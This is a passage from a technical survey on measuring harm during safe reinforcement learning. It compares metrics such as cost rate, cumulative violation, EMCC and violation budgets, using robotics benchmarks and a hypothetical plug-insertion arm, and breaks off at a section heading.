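The share of time in violation and the cost rate are identical when the cost is yes/no, as in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022), which calls the result the total cost rate. They differ when the cost grows with severity. In the five-episode log of the plug arm, 50 of 1,000 steps were unsafe, and the force above the limit, summed over those steps, was 270 newtons. The share of time in violation is therefore 5%, and the cost rate is 0.27 newtons per step.

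Ray and colleagues chose the cost rate as Safety Gym's measure of harm during training, a choice they called "nonobvious and potentially controversial". They argued that a lower rate corresponds directly to fewer unsafe events, and that a rate, unlike a total, lets readers compare runs of different lengths. They also preferred to count all cost and not only the excess over the limit, because equal sums of cost typically mean equal risk. Finally, the rate is easy to check against the limit. If $T_{\text{ep}}$ is the average episode length, the average training episode met the limit when

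$$\rho_c\, T_{\text{ep}} \le d .$$

With a limit of 25 and 1,000-step episodes, the cost rate must be at most 0.025.

Safety Gym's results show that the cost rate over a whole training run can rank methods differently from the costs of their final policies. On the six Doggo tasks, CPO's final policies exceeded the limit by more than PPO's, but CPO's cost rate over the whole run was 12% lower. Across all 18 tasks, PPO-Lagrangian had about a quarter of PPO's cost rate and CPO about two thirds. Ray and colleagues expected a limit to how far such methods could improve, because a model-free learner that doesn't store past experience has to keep having unsafe experiences to learn from them.

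They also conceded that the cost rate has two weaknesses. First, a run whose cost swings widely can have the same rate as a steady one, although the unstable run is clearly worse. Runs A and B both have a rate of 0.025, so both pass the check, even though B spent half its training at twice the limit. Second, training for much longer can hide early harm, because the rate is an average over the whole run. If run B continued for another 1,000 episodes without a violation, its rate would halve to 0.0125, but the damage from the first 500 episodes would be the same.

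### Cost above the limit

For CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues defined a measure called cumulative violation, which counts only the excess over the limit:

$$\text{CumViol} = \frac{1}{d\,(T_1 - T_0)} \int_{T_0}^{T_1} \max\!\left(\hat{C}(t) - d,\; 0\right) dt .$$

$\hat{C}(t)$ is the average cost per episode after $t$ steps, and training lasts from step $T_0$ to step $T_1$. The score is the average excess over the limit during training, divided by the limit. Run A never exceeds the limit, so it scores 0. Run B exceeds it by 25 for half of training, so its average excess is 12.5 and its score is 0.5.

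Theorists had already identified the same difference. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) compares two ways of adding up violations over $K$ episodes. With $C_k$ as the expected cost in episode $k$, they amount to

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} (C_k - d) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max(C_k - d,\; 0).$$

A cautious episode cancels out a dangerous one in the sum on the left, known as weak regret, but not in the sum on the right, known as strong regret. Comparing the cost rate with the limit is equivalent to using weak regret, while cumulative violation is a scaled form of strong regret. According to *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023), an algorithm whose strong regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes must have low violations in most of them. Slow growth in weak regret doesn't guarantee this.

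The choice between weak and strong regret can reverse a ranking. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) compared standard Lagrangian algorithms with versions modified to converge instead of oscillating. The standard algorithms did better on weak regret, but they did worse on strong regret because they kept switching between safe and unsafe policies.

Cumulative violation isn't always better than cost rate, however. It gives run A a better score than run B, even though both had 25,000 unsafe steps and B's finished policy is harmless while A's will keep taking 25 unsafe steps in every episode. Counting only the excess makes sense if the limit marks a real threshold, such as the heat a motor can shed between episodes. If the limit is 25 only by custom, there is little reason to ignore the twenty-fifth unsafe step and count the twenty-sixth. The measure also can't distinguish between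 runs that stay below the limit, and it is undefined when the limit is zero. As with cost rate, extending a run with safe episodes lowers the score, so 1,000 more would cut run B's from 0.5 to 0.25. Readers can correct for this if a study reports the total cost and the length of the run next to any average.

Leaving out part of the run is a more serious problem. *CSPO* (2026) compares a new Lagrangian-type method with 11 others on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks. One of its measures, violation frequency, is the share of training epochs (rounds of collecting data and updating the policy) in which the average cost is above the limit. It excludes the first 30% of training, so Run B would score 29% instead of 50%, and a run with violations only in its first 300 episodes would score zero. That window may suit a study of how algorithms oscillate around the limit, but on a robot the omitted part could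 include most of the damage. *CSPO* also measures time to safety, which is how long a method takes to get back under the limit after exceeding it. Unlike violation frequency, this can distinguish one long lapse from several short ones.

### One long contact or many short ones

None of these measures depends on the order of the unsafe steps within an episode. In run A, the total, the cost rate and the cumulative violation would be the same whether the robot brushed against something 25 separate times in each episode or pressed against it once for 25 steps.

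Eckel and colleagues proposed a measure that separates the two cases, called expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). For each episode, they find the longest unbroken sequence of unsafe steps and divide it by the length of the episode. They keep the highest result in each batch of episodes, meaning those collected before the next policy update, and then average over batches:

$$\text{EMCC} = \mathbb{E}_{D}\!\left[\max_{\tau \in D} \frac{m_\tau}{l_\tau}\right].$$

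Here $D$ is a batch, $\tau$ is an episode in it, $m_\tau$ is the length of the episode's longest sequence of unsafe steps, and $l_\tau$ is the episode length. The score is calculated separately for each third of training, so that good behavior later can't offset early harm. Only the highest 10% of batch results are averaged, to focus on the worst behavior.

The table applies the plain version of EMCC to the invented runs, with one episode per batch and an average over all of training.

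| Run | Unsafe steps | Cost rate | Cumulative violation | EMCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 25 isolated touches per episode | 25,000 | 0.025 | 0 | 0.001 |
| A, one 25-step contact per episode | 25,000 | 0.025 | 0 | 0.025 |
| B, isolated touches | 25,000 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 0.0005 |
| B, then 1,000 safe episodes | 25,000 | 0.0125 | 0.25 | 0.00025 |

Eckel and colleagues tested five algorithms, with three seeds each, on three Safety-Gymnasium tasks and on a simple task of their own, Circle2D. In Circle2D, a point has to get as close as possible to the center of a circular forbidden zone without entering it. Episodes last up to 50 steps and the cost limit is 5. On the hardest of its four levels, CPO and WCSAC (which limits the average cost of the worst episodes) had the same cost rate, 0.11. In the last third of training, CPO had an EMCC of 0.20 and WCSAC 0.50, equivalent to 10 and 25 unsafe steps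 in a row. However, CPO's final policy was less safe than WCSAC's, with an average cost of 8.3, which is over the limit, compared with almost zero.

In a Safety-Gymnasium task that rewards a Point robot for circling, EMCC and the cost rate ranked two algorithms in opposite order. The robot trained with SAC-Lagrangian spent more time in violation than the one trained with TRPO-Lagrangian, but in shorter stretches. Its cost rate was 0.33, compared with 0.17, while its EMCC in the last third was 0.21, compared with 0.58.

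Which robot was safer depends on the kind of harm. Short stretches of violations are better for a motor that overheats under continuous load. For collisions, EMCC can be misleading, because a damaging impact may last only a step or two. In the plug arm's log, the gentle 40-step press would score 0.2, while the 4-step knock at 60 newtons would score only 0.02, although the knock was more likely to crack the socket.

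A low EMCC can also come from an unsafe policy that keeps each violation short. On three of the four Circle2D levels, TRPO-Lagrangian had the lowest EMCC in the last two thirds of training because it had learned to cut straight across the forbidden zone. Crossing took about 9 of the 50 steps, for a score of 0.18. It also had the highest cost rate of the five algorithms on those levels, and its final policy was well over the cost limit. Eckel and colleagues therefore recommend reading EMCC alongside the cost curve. If EMCC stays low while the cost stays above the limit, the learner has probably stopped exploring and settled on an unsafe policy.

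EMCC also depends on the number of episodes per batch. In these experiments, the on-policy algorithms (CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian) collected 10 or 20 episodes per batch, and the others collected one. Suppose one episode in 20 spends half its length in a single contact and the rest have no violations. With one episode per batch, 5% of batches contain a contact, which is half of the worst 10%, so EMCC is 0.25. With ten episodes per batch, about 40% of batches contain one, including all of the worst 10%, so the same behavior gives an EMCC of 0.5. The larger batches worked against CPO, which makes its lower score than WCSAC's more convincing, but a fair comparison would use equal batches.

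Dividing by episode length helps when unsafe behavior ends episodes early. In one of the Safety-Gymnasium tasks, a one-legged hopper must keep to a speed limit, and an episode ends when it falls. In the first third of training, TRPO-Lagrangian had a lower cost per episode than SAC-LB, another of the five algorithms, but its episodes were much shorter and its EMCC was higher, at 0.85 compared with 0.76. However, 100 unsafe steps in a row score 0.5 in a 200-step episode and only 0.1 in a 1,000-step one. On a physical robot, the longest contact in seconds would be easier to interpret.

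Eckel and colleagues conclude that EMCC usually falls during training for the on-policy algorithms, so the most dangerous exploration comes early. There were exceptions, such as TRPO-Lagrangian on Point Goal, where EMCC rose from 0.34 to 0.39, but the general pattern is a good reason not to discard the first 30% of a run.

### Whose actions count

These measures depend on which episodes researchers include. Ray and colleagues wanted to count all of the learner's experience, not just separate test episodes. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues scored the exploring policy in the real-world RL suite because a real system has no separate environment for evaluation. Their software tracks violations throughout training, but their graphs show only those that occur after the learner has converged.

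It is less clear whether the costs reported for CRAX come from training or from separate test episodes. Tomilin and colleagues define $\hat{C}(t)$ as an "evaluated" episodic cost, which suggests test episodes, but an appendix on settings says the reported costs come from training episodes and are logged every million steps. Even if they do come from training, that interval is long for a physical robot, at 25 times the length of a whole 40,000-step run on the Open Ant.

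Test episodes can miss harm because many algorithms add random noise to their actions during training and switch it off for testing. Suppose the plug arm's policy aims for a force of 17 newtons, and exploration adds bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of 3 newtons. The force then exceeds the 20-newton limit on about 16% of contact steps. With 100 contact steps per episode, the arm exceeds the limit about 16 times in each training episode and never in a test without noise. If the laboratory runs test episodes after every 100 training episodes, its graph will show zero violations even though the arm pushes too hard about 1,600 times between tests.

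Recent papers still rely on separate tests. *CAPSULE* (2026) reports that its method greatly reduces violations on simulated walking and hopping tasks, but its curves come from ten evaluation episodes after each training update. They show how safe each successive policy was when tested, which may differ from how safely the robot behaved while learning. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests finished policies thoroughly. It trains each method with ten seeds, selects one saved policy per seed and tests each for 1,000 episodes. Its results include the largest violation in any of the 10,000 episodes, which would reveal a rare hard impact that averages can hide. Researchers could calculate the same figure from training data, but the paper's figure covers only the selected policies.

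Test episodes can also exaggerate the harm done in training if a method uses a safety filter while it learns. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020), a learned model estimates how dangerous each action proposed by the policy is, and the program draws new actions until it finds one that seems safe enough. A test of the policy alone could therefore include violations that the robot never committed in training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) gives separate safety guarantees for training, when its method intervenes to prevent dangerous actions, and for the finished policy, which runs without the intervention.

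A measure of harm during training should score the actions the robot carried out, including exploration noise and any corrections by a filter. Tests of the policy alone don't measure this harm, so both results are worth reporting. *Learn With Imagination* (2023) reports reward, cost and cost rate separately for training and evaluation, along with how often its safety mechanism intervened. On a physical robot, the total should also include violations in the test episodes, since a fall during a test breaks the same parts as a fall during training.

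### What CRAX's final scores left out

Tomilin and colleagues calculated cumulative violation for four of their methods, on the easiest level of all eight tasks with ten seeds. They paired it with a measure of how early each method learned, called reward efficiency:

$$\text{RewEff} = \frac{R_{\text{mean}}}{R_{\text{best}}} .$$

$R_{\text{mean}}$ is the method's return per episode, averaged over all of training, and $R_{\text{best}}$ is the best final return among the safe methods on that task. A method that climbs steadily from zero to the best return in the first half of training, and then stays there, scores 0.75. Because the score is relative to $R_{\text{best}}$, adding a safe method with a higher final return lowers the other methods' scores.

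P3O learned fastest on average, with a mean reward efficiency of 0.59, compared with 0.51 for PPO-Lagrangian and 0.48 for PPO-PID. It also had the highest cumulative violation on five of the eight tasks, although FOCOPS had the highest reward efficiency on three of those five (reaching, pushing and Goal). On the low ceiling and walker tasks, no method ever exceeded the limit, and on the circle task another method had a higher cumulative violation than P3O.

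The difference between training and final behavior was greatest on the humanoid's speed-limit task. All four methods finished below the limit of 25, with average costs between 3.1 and 19.3, but three of them had exceeded it during training. P3O appears safe in the table of final results, with a cost of 19.3, but its average excess over the whole run was more than 25 per episode. The run lasted 500 million steps and no episode was longer than 2,000, so there were at least 250,000 episodes and P3O's total cost above the limit was more than six million.

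PPO-PID and PPO-Lagrangian also looked similar at the end but differed in cumulative violation. PPO-PID, whose feedback controller is meant to stop the penalty from overshooting, had less excess cost on every task where either method broke the limit. All four methods had noticeable violations on the pushing and circle tasks. Tomilin and colleagues attribute this to the need to discover which behaviors are unsafe before avoiding them. A method with suitable prior knowledge might avoid these violations.

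FOCOPS was the only method that stayed within the limit throughout training on the humanoid's speed-limit task. But it barely learned to walk, with a final return of 228 compared with 2,443 for PPO-Lagrangian, so staying within the limit is weak evidence that it explores safely.

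## Comparing methods at equal violations

The measures above give each method at least two scores, one for performance and one for harm. The comparison is easy if one method is better on both, but more often one performs better and the other does less harm. Researchers then need a rule for ranking them, or an experiment that holds harm equal and compares performance.

### Safety Gym's dominance rules

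Ray and colleagues compared training runs in Safety Gym using two rules:

1. Every run that ends with a policy over the cost limit ranks below every run that meets the limit, whatever their returns.
2. Among runs of equal length that meet the limit, one dominates another if it is no worse on return and on cost rate (cost per step over the whole of training) and better on at least one of them.

They described these as common rules and said that other rules are also reasonable. The Robot Air Hockey Challenge, covered later, also ranks by safety class.

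The rules leave many pairs unranked, including the two safest methods in Ray and colleagues' results. Across the 18 constrained tasks, TRPO-Lagrangian's average return was 38% higher than PPO-Lagrangian's, but its average cost rate was also 8% higher, so neither dominates. Both rank above CPO because CPO clearly exceeded the cost limit, even though its return was more than twice that of either method.

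Like CRAX's count of safe results, the rules treat a robot that narrowly exceeds the limit the same as one that far exceeds it, and rank both below one that barely moves. Ray and colleagues defended a sharp threshold by arguing that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, beyond which lowering the cost no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. That argument works for a limit based on what the hardware can withstand, but not for one set by convention.

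### Current practice: pairs of scores

The results for SB-TRPO are a good example of how recent papers report both sides. For each method and task, Wagner and colleagues give the average return, the average cost, the safety probability (the share of episodes with no violation) and a measure called safe reward. Safe reward is the average return after every episode with a violation has its return set to zero:

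$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i\,\mathbf{1}[C_i = 0] ,$$

where $R_i$ and $C_i$ are the return and cost of episode $i$. A policy that earns 10 in every episode but has a violation in half of them gets a safe reward of 5.

The table shows results for five of the 11 methods on Level 2 of Goal with the Point robot, averaged over five seeds. All the existing methods had a cost limit of zero.

| Method | Safe reward | Safety probability | Return | Cost |
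|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 1.6 | 0.68 | 2.4 | 18 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1.3 | 0.47 | 2.8 | 42 |
| FOCOPS | 2.2 | 0.34 | 6.5 | 88 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.09 | 0.79 | 0.11 | 17 |
| CPO | −1.3 | 0.86 | −1.5 | 9.3 |

Wagner and colleagues print a pair of scores in grey if another method dominates it. The result depends on which scores are paired. SB-TRPO dominates PPO-Lagrangian on safe reward and safety probability, but not on return and cost, because PPO-Lagrangian's return was slightly higher. No method dominates CPO on either pair, although its robot would have scored higher by standing still. To avoid presenting such methods as winners, Wagner and colleagues bold a safe reward only if the method's safety probability is at least 50%, and a safety probability only if its safe reward is positive.

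All four numbers cover the last 50 episodes of training, which suits Wagner and colleagues' focus on the finished policy. A study of safe exploration could use the same layout but would also have to report violations from the rest of the run.

### Two ways to draw a safety–performance curve

A table like this gives one point per method. A safety–performance curve plots each method's performance against the violations it was allowed or incurred, so a reader can choose a level of violations and compare the methods at that level.

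One version requires retraining at several cost limits:

1. Before training, choose the limits. Include the one that the application needs, and some on either side of it.
2. Train every method from scratch at every limit, with the same number of steps and seeds and the same prior knowledge.
3. For each run, record the final performance and the harm done, such as the total number of violations in training.
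4. Plot performance against the recorded harm. Plotting it against the limit would hide the fact that some methods overshoot and others stay far below.
5. Join up each method's points and compare the methods at the same level of harm.

*SAFER* (2022) includes a sweep of this kind on one task and reports the success rate and total training violations for each safety bound.

The other version needs only one setting per method:

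1. At regular intervals during training, log the current performance and the running total of violations.
2. Plot the performance against that total instead of against time steps.
3. To average over seeds, take each seed's performance at the moment it reached a given number of violations. If a run ended before reaching that number, keep its last score and state how many runs this affects.

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, used a plot of return against violations as their main criterion. They tested each method on four simulated robots with five seeds. A violation was a fall or, for the half-cheetah, a head touching the ground, and it ended the episode. They removed the usual bonus for staying upright from the reward, because with it, avoiding falls would have raised a method's return as well as reducing its violations. Their own method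 learns a model of the robot's dynamics and heavily penalizes unsafe outcomes that the model predicts a few steps ahead. It reached returns comparable to those of several model-free methods with far fewer violations.

A plot of return against violations has no time axis, so a method that takes ten times as long can look just as good. *Skill-based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Risk Planning* (2025) also plots return and total violations separately against time steps, which shows how long each method takes.

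Retraining at several limits takes much more robot time than drawing a single-run curve. On the Open Ant, where a run lasts 80 minutes, five seeds at one setting would take under seven hours per method. Retraining at five limits would take 33 hours and cause far more falls. But the single-run curve can underrate a method at low levels of harm. Its early part shows what the robot could do after ten falls when trained without a tight limit, and under a tighter limit it might have learned more from the same number of falls. A laboratory could reasonably retrain at several limits in simulation and draw only the single-run curve on hardware.

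### Why a tighter limit costs more than a looser one gains

Tomilin and colleagues retrained PPO-Lagrangian in CRAX at cost limits of 15, 25 and 35. The method adapted reliably to each limit, but tightening the limit from 25 to 15 reduced reward substantially more than loosening it from 25 to 35 increased it.

There is a mathematical reason to expect this. Let $R^*(d)$ be the highest average return that any policy can achieve at limit $d$. Before each episode, someone could toss a coin and run the best policy for a limit of 15 on heads and the best policy for 35 on tails. The average cost would be at most 25, and the return would be halfway between the two. The best policy for 25 must do at least as well, so

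$$R^*(25) \ge \tfrac12 R^*(15) + \tfrac12 R^*(35), \quad\text{which means}\quad R^*(25) - R^*(15) \;\ge\; R^*(35) - R^*(25) .$$

PPO-Lagrangian doesn't necessarily find the best policy, so the result wasn't guaranteed. Still, the argument suggests that a sweep should include tight limits, where each unit of cost matters most and methods that perform similarly at a limit of 25 may perform differently. Tomilin and colleagues swept only one method, so they didn't test this.

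Wagner and colleagues raised the cost limit from 0 to 15 for the existing methods they tested. On the easier tasks, these methods became much less safe without earning much more reward. On the harder tasks, reward rose modestly and safety clearly fell. SB-TRPO has no cost limit to vary, but its caution depends on a setting for the share of the largest possible cost reduction that each update must achieve. Varying this share from 0.6 to 0.9 moved the policies along a nearly straight line on a plot of reward and safety probability, and the other methods mostly fell below that line. Any setting that controls caution can therefore be varied to produce a curve, as long as the axes show measured results and not the setting itself.

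### Budgeted MDPs: one policy for every limit

Retraining is necessary because a CMDP method learns for one cost limit, which someone has to fix beforehand. A budgeted Markov decision process, or budgeted MDP, removes that restriction. (The "budget" in its name is a cost limit, not a total for the training run.) The policy receives the limit $d$ as an extra input along with the sensor readings. Training then seeks a single policy that solves

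$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi(\cdot \mid d)}\!\left[\sum_t r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi(\cdot \mid d)}\!\left[\sum_t c_t\right] \le d$$

for every $d$ in a chosen range. Carrara, Laroche and colleagues (2019), in *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space*, extended the idea to continuous states and unknown dynamics, with later costs and rewards discounted. They draw the starting limit of each training episode at random from the whole range, so the learner practices both cautious and risky behavior. With each action, the policy also sets the limit for what follows. The method worked on a simulated dialogue system and simulated driving, although Carrara and colleagues could not guarantee that it always converges.

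Dulac-Arnold and colleagues explain that after training, the user can examine the return at each constraint level and choose a level. They think this works well for systems where small violations are acceptable in exchange for a large improvement.

A budgeted MDP yields a whole curve from one training run, but the curve describes the finished policy. That policy was trained under both loose and tight limits, so its training violations can't be assigned to any single point on the curve. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) presents a related method that tracks how much of the limit remains and learns entirely from recorded data. This avoids new violations during training, but any harm done while collecting the data still counts.

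A policy that must work under different cost limits needs to be tested at each limit, because an average over all of them can mislead. In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where the limit varies between deployments, the method A-Lag had a lower average cost than Safe AD on the half-cheetah but exceeded its limit more often.

### Stopping after a fixed number of violations

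Neither a cost limit nor a budgeted MDP fixes how much harm a robot does over its whole training run. A violation budget does. Researchers choose a number $B$, and a method's training stops, or its score freezes, when it has used up its $B$ violations. If $R(n)$ is the performance after $n$ steps, $n_B$ is the step of the $B$-th violation and $n_{\max}$ is the longest run allowed, the score is

$$P(B) = R\big(\min(n_B,\, n_{\max})\big) .$$

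Safe exploration benchmarks rarely set a budget of permitted violations, but such budgets have precedents in the tuning of robot controllers. Engineers often tune controllers by Bayesian optimization, which uses the results so far to decide which settings to try next. The review *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) treats problems with a limited number of permitted violations as a separate category.

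Marco, von Rohr and colleagues (2020), in *Excursion Search for Constrained Bayesian Optimization under a Limited Budget of Failures*, allowed at most $B$ failures in $T$ trials. In one experiment, each method could try 100 controllers for a simulated cart-pole, with at most 15 failures. A failure meant the cart went too far along its track, which on real equipment would trigger an emergency stop and require a manual reset. Their method tries riskier controllers while it has many failures left and safer ones after each failure. Over ten repetitions, it found a better controller than two existing methods.

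Marco and colleagues stopped the existing methods once they had used up their allowed failures, and used their last score. On a six-dimensional mathematical test function with 10 failures allowed, the new method averaged 90 safe trials, compared with 61 and 68 for the others. Its final error was also lower, at 0.09 compared with 0.14 and 0.33, though it varied widely between repetitions. But the existing methods had no information about how many failures remained. A comparison under a violation budget is fairer if either all the methods or none of them can use that number.

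*Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* (2026) uses a related rule that lets a simulated navigating robot collide up to $K$ times per episode before the scene resets. The rule is meant to help the robot learn more from each episode, and it doesn't cap total harm because the count restarts every time. The paper also mentions a problem that applies to any budget, which is that a stuck robot can keep bumping into the same obstacle. If every contact counts, one mistake could use up a whole budget, so the counting rule should define when repeated contacts become a new event.

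Most benchmarks instead stop every method after the same number of steps, and hardware studies often allow the same number of hours.

| Stop after a fixed number of | Equal for all methods | Free to vary | Tends to favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time steps | Amount of experience | Violations, hours | Learners that need little data, even if they do more damage |
| Robot hours | Time on the hardware | Violations, steps | Methods that need few resets and little computing between steps |
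| Violations | Counted harm | Steps, hours | Cautious methods, even if they are slow |

Measuring robot hours already penalizes violations a little, since each fall takes time to clear up. A violation budget needs a cap on time or steps as well, because a very cautious robot might never use it up. Marco and colleagues used both, with a budget of $B$ failures and a cap of $T$ trials.

### An example where the ranking reverses

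Two hypothetical methods, A and B, train the plug arm from the same starting policy. Each push above 20 newtons counts as one violation. The table gives the share of plugs inserted successfully and the hours of training when each method reached a given number of violations.

| Violations so far | A: success | A: hours | B: success | B: hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 1.5 | 35% | 0.5 |
| 20 | 66% | 3 | 52% | 1 |
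| 30 | 68% | 5 | 68% | 1.5 |
| 50 | 70% | 12 | 85% | 3 |

A leads B by 25 percentage points when each method is allowed 10 violations, but B leads by 15 points when each is allowed 50. The curves cross at 30 violations. A comparison at equal hours would not show A's advantage, because B leads after both 1.5 hours (68% to 60%), with three times as many violations as A, and 3 hours (85% to 66%), with two and a half times as many.

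The better method depends on the laboratory's constraints. A laboratory with only ten sockets should use A if every hard push cracks one, while B is better where sockets are cheap and robot time is scarce. Authors should use such constraints to set the violation budget before training, because setting it afterward would let them choose the winner. Publishing the whole curve lets readers with a different budget draw their own conclusion. Results at small budgets depend more on luck, since one early accident uses up a tenth of a budget of ten, so they need enough repeated runs.

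### Objections to a violation budget

A count of violations treats a scratch and a broken arm alike. In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, A-Lag exceeded its cost limit in 18% of episodes on the simulated ant, and Safe AD in 36%. A-Lag's breaches were about twice as large, however, so the average excess per episode was about 2.2 for both. A-Lag would look safer by number of violations but about equal to Safe AD by a total weighted by severity.

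A budget can measure severity instead of counting events. Xu, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *VABO*, did this for cooling equipment, where a brief, slight overshoot in temperature is acceptable but a large one can damage the hardware. If $g(\theta_t)$ is the amount by which trial $t$ exceeds a safety threshold, with negative values meaning that it stayed below, they require

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} c\big(\max(g(\theta_t),\, 0)\big) \le B .$$

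The designer chooses the function $c$, which must be zero when there is no violation and must never fall as the violation grows. Each constraint can have its own function and budget. Setting $B = 0$ forbids violations, and setting $B = \infty$ places no limit on them.

For the plug arm, $c$ could be the square of the excess force in newtons, summed over time steps. The gentle 40-step press at 22 newtons in the earlier log would use 160 units of the budget, and the 4-step knock at 60 newtons would use 6,400. This tracks damage more closely than a count of steps, but the square is only a guess about how sockets break. Authors who use such a weighting should also publish the unweighted log.

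Another worry is that a robot can stay within its violation budget by doing nothing. In *Skill-based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Risk Planning*, CPQ had the fewest training violations but never learned to perform the tasks acceptably. On the hopper's speed-limit task, Wagner and colleagues found that C-TRPO, a variant of CPO, had almost no violations but a return of 4.2, compared with 860 for SB-TRPO.

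Idle robots are a serious problem for any ranking by violations alone. A violation budget ranks methods by performance, so an idle robot scores close to zero unless it is rewarded just for standing upright. Idle steps also don't reduce the total number of violations, though they do reduce a cost rate. A method could still explore recklessly until it had one violation left and then stop exploring. That is a legitimate way to use the budget if it reflects how much damage the laboratory can accept.

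Methods that never have a violation have a single point at zero instead of a curve. The same is true of methods that learn entirely from recorded data. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) lists zero training violations for one such method, IQL, because it never acted during training. But with a recovery mechanism attached, its finished policy had a violation rate of 11.6% over 500 test episodes with the Car robot.

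Methods that have no violations in training can still go on the same graph, as points at zero. The other methods' curves then show how many violations they need to match that performance. Two methods that both stay at zero can be compared by performance against time. Marco and colleagues point out that a method that never risks a failure may miss better solutions outside the region it knows to be safe. If a few failures are acceptable, another method may perform much better with five violations than this one does with none.

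*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction* (2022) scores each method with a single number, its return as a fraction of the maximum divided by its number of violations. A robot that reaches 90% of the maximum return with 90 violations ties with one that reaches 10% with 10 violations, at 0.01 each. A robot that reaches 5% with one violation scores 0.05, five times as high as either. The score is undefined for a method with no violations. The paper also plots return against total violations, which shows the trade-off that the ratio hides.

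Any single score that combines performance and harm fixes how much weight each gets. Safe reward, for example, lets one violation cancel a whole episode's return. A laboratory that knows what a broken socket costs can choose sensible weights for itself, but other laboratories have different costs and can apply their own weights only if papers report performance and harm separately.

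## How many runs and trials a comparison needs

Even when methods are compared at equal numbers of violations, their ranking can be due to chance. Two runs of the same method with different seeds may break different numbers of sockets and end with policies of different quality. The same policy may also succeed in one test and fail in the next.

### Training runs and test trials

A laboratory can repeat an experiment by training a new policy with a different seed or by running another trial of a policy it has already trained. More trials show more precisely how often that policy succeeds, but only more training runs reduce the uncertainty about what the method usually produces. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), which reports three training seeds with 40 simulated trials each, warns that an interval calculated from one policy's trials doesn't describe the variation between seeds.

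Both kinds of variation can be large. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) used human demonstrations to teach a low-cost arm to put a ball in a basket, and tested each policy in blocks of ten attempts. When the same policy was tested in two blocks, the number of successes differed by two on average. Chance alone would produce a difference of about 1.8 for a policy that succeeds half the time. Retraining can change the results more. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) reports on four policies trained with the same method and the same 200 demonstrations but different seeds. In ten attempts each, they got the arm moving 2, 3, 6 and 10 times.

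If a laboratory trains a method $K$ times and gives each resulting policy $J$ trials, the variance of the average success rate is

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{trial}}^2}{K J} ,$$

where $\sigma_{\text{run}}^2$ is the variance between runs and $\sigma_{\text{trial}}^2$ the variance between trials of one policy. Extra trials shrink only the second term. *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges* (2026) derives the same kind of floor for test layouts: no amount of repetition on a few layouts can make up for having only a few.

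Suppose the plug arm succeeds 70% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between runs. Three runs with 50 trials each give an average with a standard error of 6.8 points. Unlimited trials of the same three policies would lower the standard error only to 5.8 points. Six runs with 25 trials each, also 150 trials in total, would lower it to 5.5.

For violations during training, each run yields one total, and later trials can't make that total more representative. A laboratory that trains a method once has a sample of one, even if the run lasted 10,000 episodes. This is why *SEVI* (2026), a hardware study of safe learning, repeated the whole three-hour training session three times for each method.

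### CRAX with 20 seeds

Tomilin and colleagues used CRAX's speed to measure how much seeds matter. They trained the seven safe methods and PPO with 20 seeds on the easiest level of all eight tasks, for a total of 1,280 runs of 500 million steps each. They calculated a 95% confidence interval for each average final score. If many laboratories repeated an experiment, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true average.

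The half-width of the interval, averaged over tasks, methods, and both reward and cost, fell from about 90% of the mean with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five. For an average reward of 50, that means a range of 5 to 95 with two seeds, 30 to 70 with three and 39 to 61 with five. Further seeds helped less. The standard interval for the average of $n$ runs shrinks in a similar way:

$$\bar{x} \pm t_n \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} .$$

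Here $\bar{x}$ is the average and $s$ the standard deviation across runs. The multiplier $t_n$, from Student's t-distribution, is larger for fewer runs because they give a poorer estimate of $s$. It is 12.7 for two runs, 4.3 for three, 2.8 for five and 2.1 for 20.

With ten seeds, the number used for CRAX's main results, the half-width was about 5% on the Goal and circle tasks but about 30% on the pushing, walker and spider tasks. With 20 seeds, it was still about 30% on the hardest tasks, because the learner occasionally failed to find a useful policy.

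On the reaching and pushing tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree more closely than all 20 did. A reader could not have known this from the three-seed interval alone, since its width comes from the spread of those three runs.

Doing too few runs is most dangerous with a method that usually works but sometimes fails badly. If one training run in five wrecks the robot, a laboratory that does three runs has a 51% chance of never seeing the failure ($0.8^3$). That chance falls to 11% with ten runs and 1% with 20.

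Such uneven results are common enough to plan for. *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained standard algorithms 100 times on each of 59 simulated tasks. Some of PPO's results formed a bell curve, while others had a long tail or two separate peaks. The range within one standard error of the average covers only a small part of such a distribution. Anyone about to train a single robot also needs to know the range of outcomes, such as the 5th to 95th percentile.

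A rough calculation before the experiment shows how large a difference it could detect. Suppose total violations vary between runs with a standard deviation of 10 for both methods. For a 95% interval on the difference to exclude zero, the two averages would have to differ by about 23 with three runs per method, 15 with five, 9 with ten and 6 with 20. If the expected difference is 5, even 20 runs per method are too few.

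### Interquartile means and bootstrap intervals

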